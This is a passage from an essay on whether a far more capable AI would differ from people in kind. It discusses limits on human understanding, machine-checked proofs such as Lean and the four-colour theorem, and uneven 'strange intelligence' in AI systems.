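This gap is a difference in degree because more time would close it, but no person will ever have 3,200 years. The practical consequences can also be permanent. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) points out that people may need to solve a problem to preserve the conditions that let them keep solving problems. If an asteroid will hit the Earth in ten years, a deflection method that takes people fifty years to understand is as useless to them as one they could never understand.

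People could divide the work, but only if the longer explanation splits into parts that make sense separately. If 1,000 people each took a thousandth of it, they could finish in about three years. No single person would understand the whole, but the same is true of an airliner, which engineers build by specialising and trusting each other's work.

Adding hardware to the brain, as Deutsch proposes, might not help much. According to Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, Zheng and Meister's research suggests that a person connected directly to a computer would still communicate with it at about 10 bits per second. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told *Scientific American* that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could overcome this limit, though he added that nobody knows why it exists. Until someone does, it is too early to say that engineers could never remove it.

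Shortening a long explanation is a better hope, but Yampolskiy argues that this is not always possible, because there are fewer short messages than long ones. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings (four with two digits, two with one, and the empty string), so the eight cannot each be assigned a different shorter one. The same holds at any length, and fewer than one long string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 digits or more.

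This is correct, but it is about strings in general, and most strings look like random noise. Useful explanations are often very short compared with what they explain. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line and covers the paths of planets, moons and comets.

Yampolskiy also sets a very high standard for explanations. In his example, a program uses 100 facts about a person to decide whether to give them a loan. The applicant would learn little from an accurate list of all 100 facts and their weights, while an explanation using only the two most important facts would be clear but incomplete. He concludes that an explanation can't be both completely accurate and understandable. But people rarely need complete accuracy. An applicant who learns that they would have got the loan with $5,000 less debt knows something true and useful. However, someone who can't check the full account also can't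 tell whether the short version is honest.

### What each depth of flaw predicts

We would expect people to react differently to a more capable mind's arguments depending on whether their errors come from slips, shortcuts, fixed limits or faulty standards.

| Source of human error | How people would react to a good argument | What would help them |
|---|---|---|
| Slips of attention | They accept it as soon as they look again | A reminder |
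| Replaceable shortcuts | They accept it and learn to use the method themselves | Teaching and practice |
| Fixed limits | They accept each step but can't hold the whole argument in mind | Paper, time and dividing the work |
| Faulty standards | They reject it even when it is short and they understand every step | Perhaps nothing |

A far more capable machine would differ from people in kind only if the standard people use to judge arguments were faulty. To detect such a fault, people would need to find a short, correct argument that everyone understood but most people rejected. The closest example is the students who preferred the argument from resemblance in the Linda problem, but many people who study probability accept the correct argument. If everyone made the same error, everyone would reject the machine's argument, and the simplest explanation would often be that the machine was wrong.

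Being baffled by a mind is, alone, poor evidence that it differs from ours in kind. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) discusses strategies that people couldn't recognise in advance as successful because they don't know the facts behind them. It quotes the comparison that people in the tenth century couldn't have foreseen what people in the twentieth could do, although both had the same kind of brain. A tenth-century king would have thought it absurd to plan a war around messages sent invisibly through the air, but a child from his court could have learned to build a radio if brought up in the twentieth century.

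A machine could astonish everyone and still differ from people only in what it knows. To find out, people would have to test its methods and try to learn the ones that worked. If they succeeded, the gap was one of knowledge. If they failed, the cause might be a fixed limit, a concept they can't form, or poor teaching. If people understood the methods, saw them succeed repeatedly, and still judged the reasoning to be bad, that would suggest their standard for good reasoning was faulty.

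People might never reach that last stage, because repeated success tends to change their idea of good reasoning, as it seems to have done for Go professionals. A faulty standard of reasoning would be more likely to survive in fields where performance isn't scored.

### Proofs that people can trust without following

Mathematicians can check a result without understanding how anyone found it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof required a computer to check more than a thousand cases, and some mathematicians were uneasy because no person could check them all by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a proof-checking program could verify from beginning to end.

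The part of a proof checker that tests each step can be small enough for experts to examine thoroughly. People who trust it can trust any proof it accepts, however long, even one by a machine whose methods they don't understand. They can build on the result even though they still don't know why it is true.

By 2026, AI systems were writing proofs of new results in research mathematics. Proof-checking software had accepted some of them. Others were written only in ordinary mathematical prose, where mistakes can go unnoticed until an expert reads closely, so people still have to check them slowly by hand.

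A proof checker also doesn't check whether the statement it verifies is the one people care about. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because there are no negative natural numbers. Someone who forgets this may write a statement that is true for a trivial reason and has little to do with the original question. So even if the proof is too long for anyone to read, a person who understands the subject still has to read the statement and its definitions.

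These results are good evidence that machines can now find some proofs that people had not found. They are weaker evidence that people couldn't have found those proofs, since a mathematician might have done so a few years later. They give very little support to the idea that people have faulty standards of deduction. A proof checker uses rules that mathematicians already accept, so every proof that passes is valid by human standards. If the result surprises people, their intuition was wrong, and they can correct it using those same standards.

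A short, verified proof that no mathematician could understand after years of study would be better evidence of a difference in kind than a very long one, which people might fail to understand only because of its length.

### Abilities that are uneven in unfamiliar ways

A machine's success in mathematics is also weak evidence of how well it will do elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues against ranking minds on a single scale, with animals near the bottom, people in the middle and superintelligence at the top. It defines intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are very many goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count.

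Suppose a machine scores 95 in mathematics and 30 in handling household objects, while a person scores 50 and 90. Which of them scores higher overall depends on how much each skill counts.

| Weight on mathematics | Weight on handling objects | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 82 | 58 |
| 20% | 80% | 43 | 82 |

This problem disappears if the machine does better at everything, because it then comes out ahead whatever the weights. Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence comes close to requiring this, since it must greatly outperform people in virtually all domains of interest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't rule out such a machine, but they think it much more likely that machines will go on combining superhuman abilities with surprising failures, because machines work so differently from brains.

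Chilson and Schwitzgebel illustrate this with programs that recognise images. An engineer can change a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program mistakes the object in it for something else entirely. Experiments they cite from 2019 found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the picture that people can't see. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them with optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people are unintelligent.

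They call this strange intelligence, in contrast to the familiar intelligence of minds that work like ours. On this view, one absurd mistake doesn't show that a machine is generally stupid, nor does a high IQ score show that it is generally clever. Their argument is about the likely pattern of strengths and weaknesses, so it doesn't depend on any particular weakness, which developers can remove in the next model. It would be much weaker if machines came to match people at nearly everything, including physical work.

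A mind can be strange without being different in kind. A machine and a person may fail at different tasks for the same ordinary reasons, such as too little practice or too little memory. Strangeness does affect how much people could learn from such a mind. It is more likely to notice errors that all people share, but it would also make errors that people don't expect and may not know how to look for. People would therefore need to test its claims most carefully where it could help them most.
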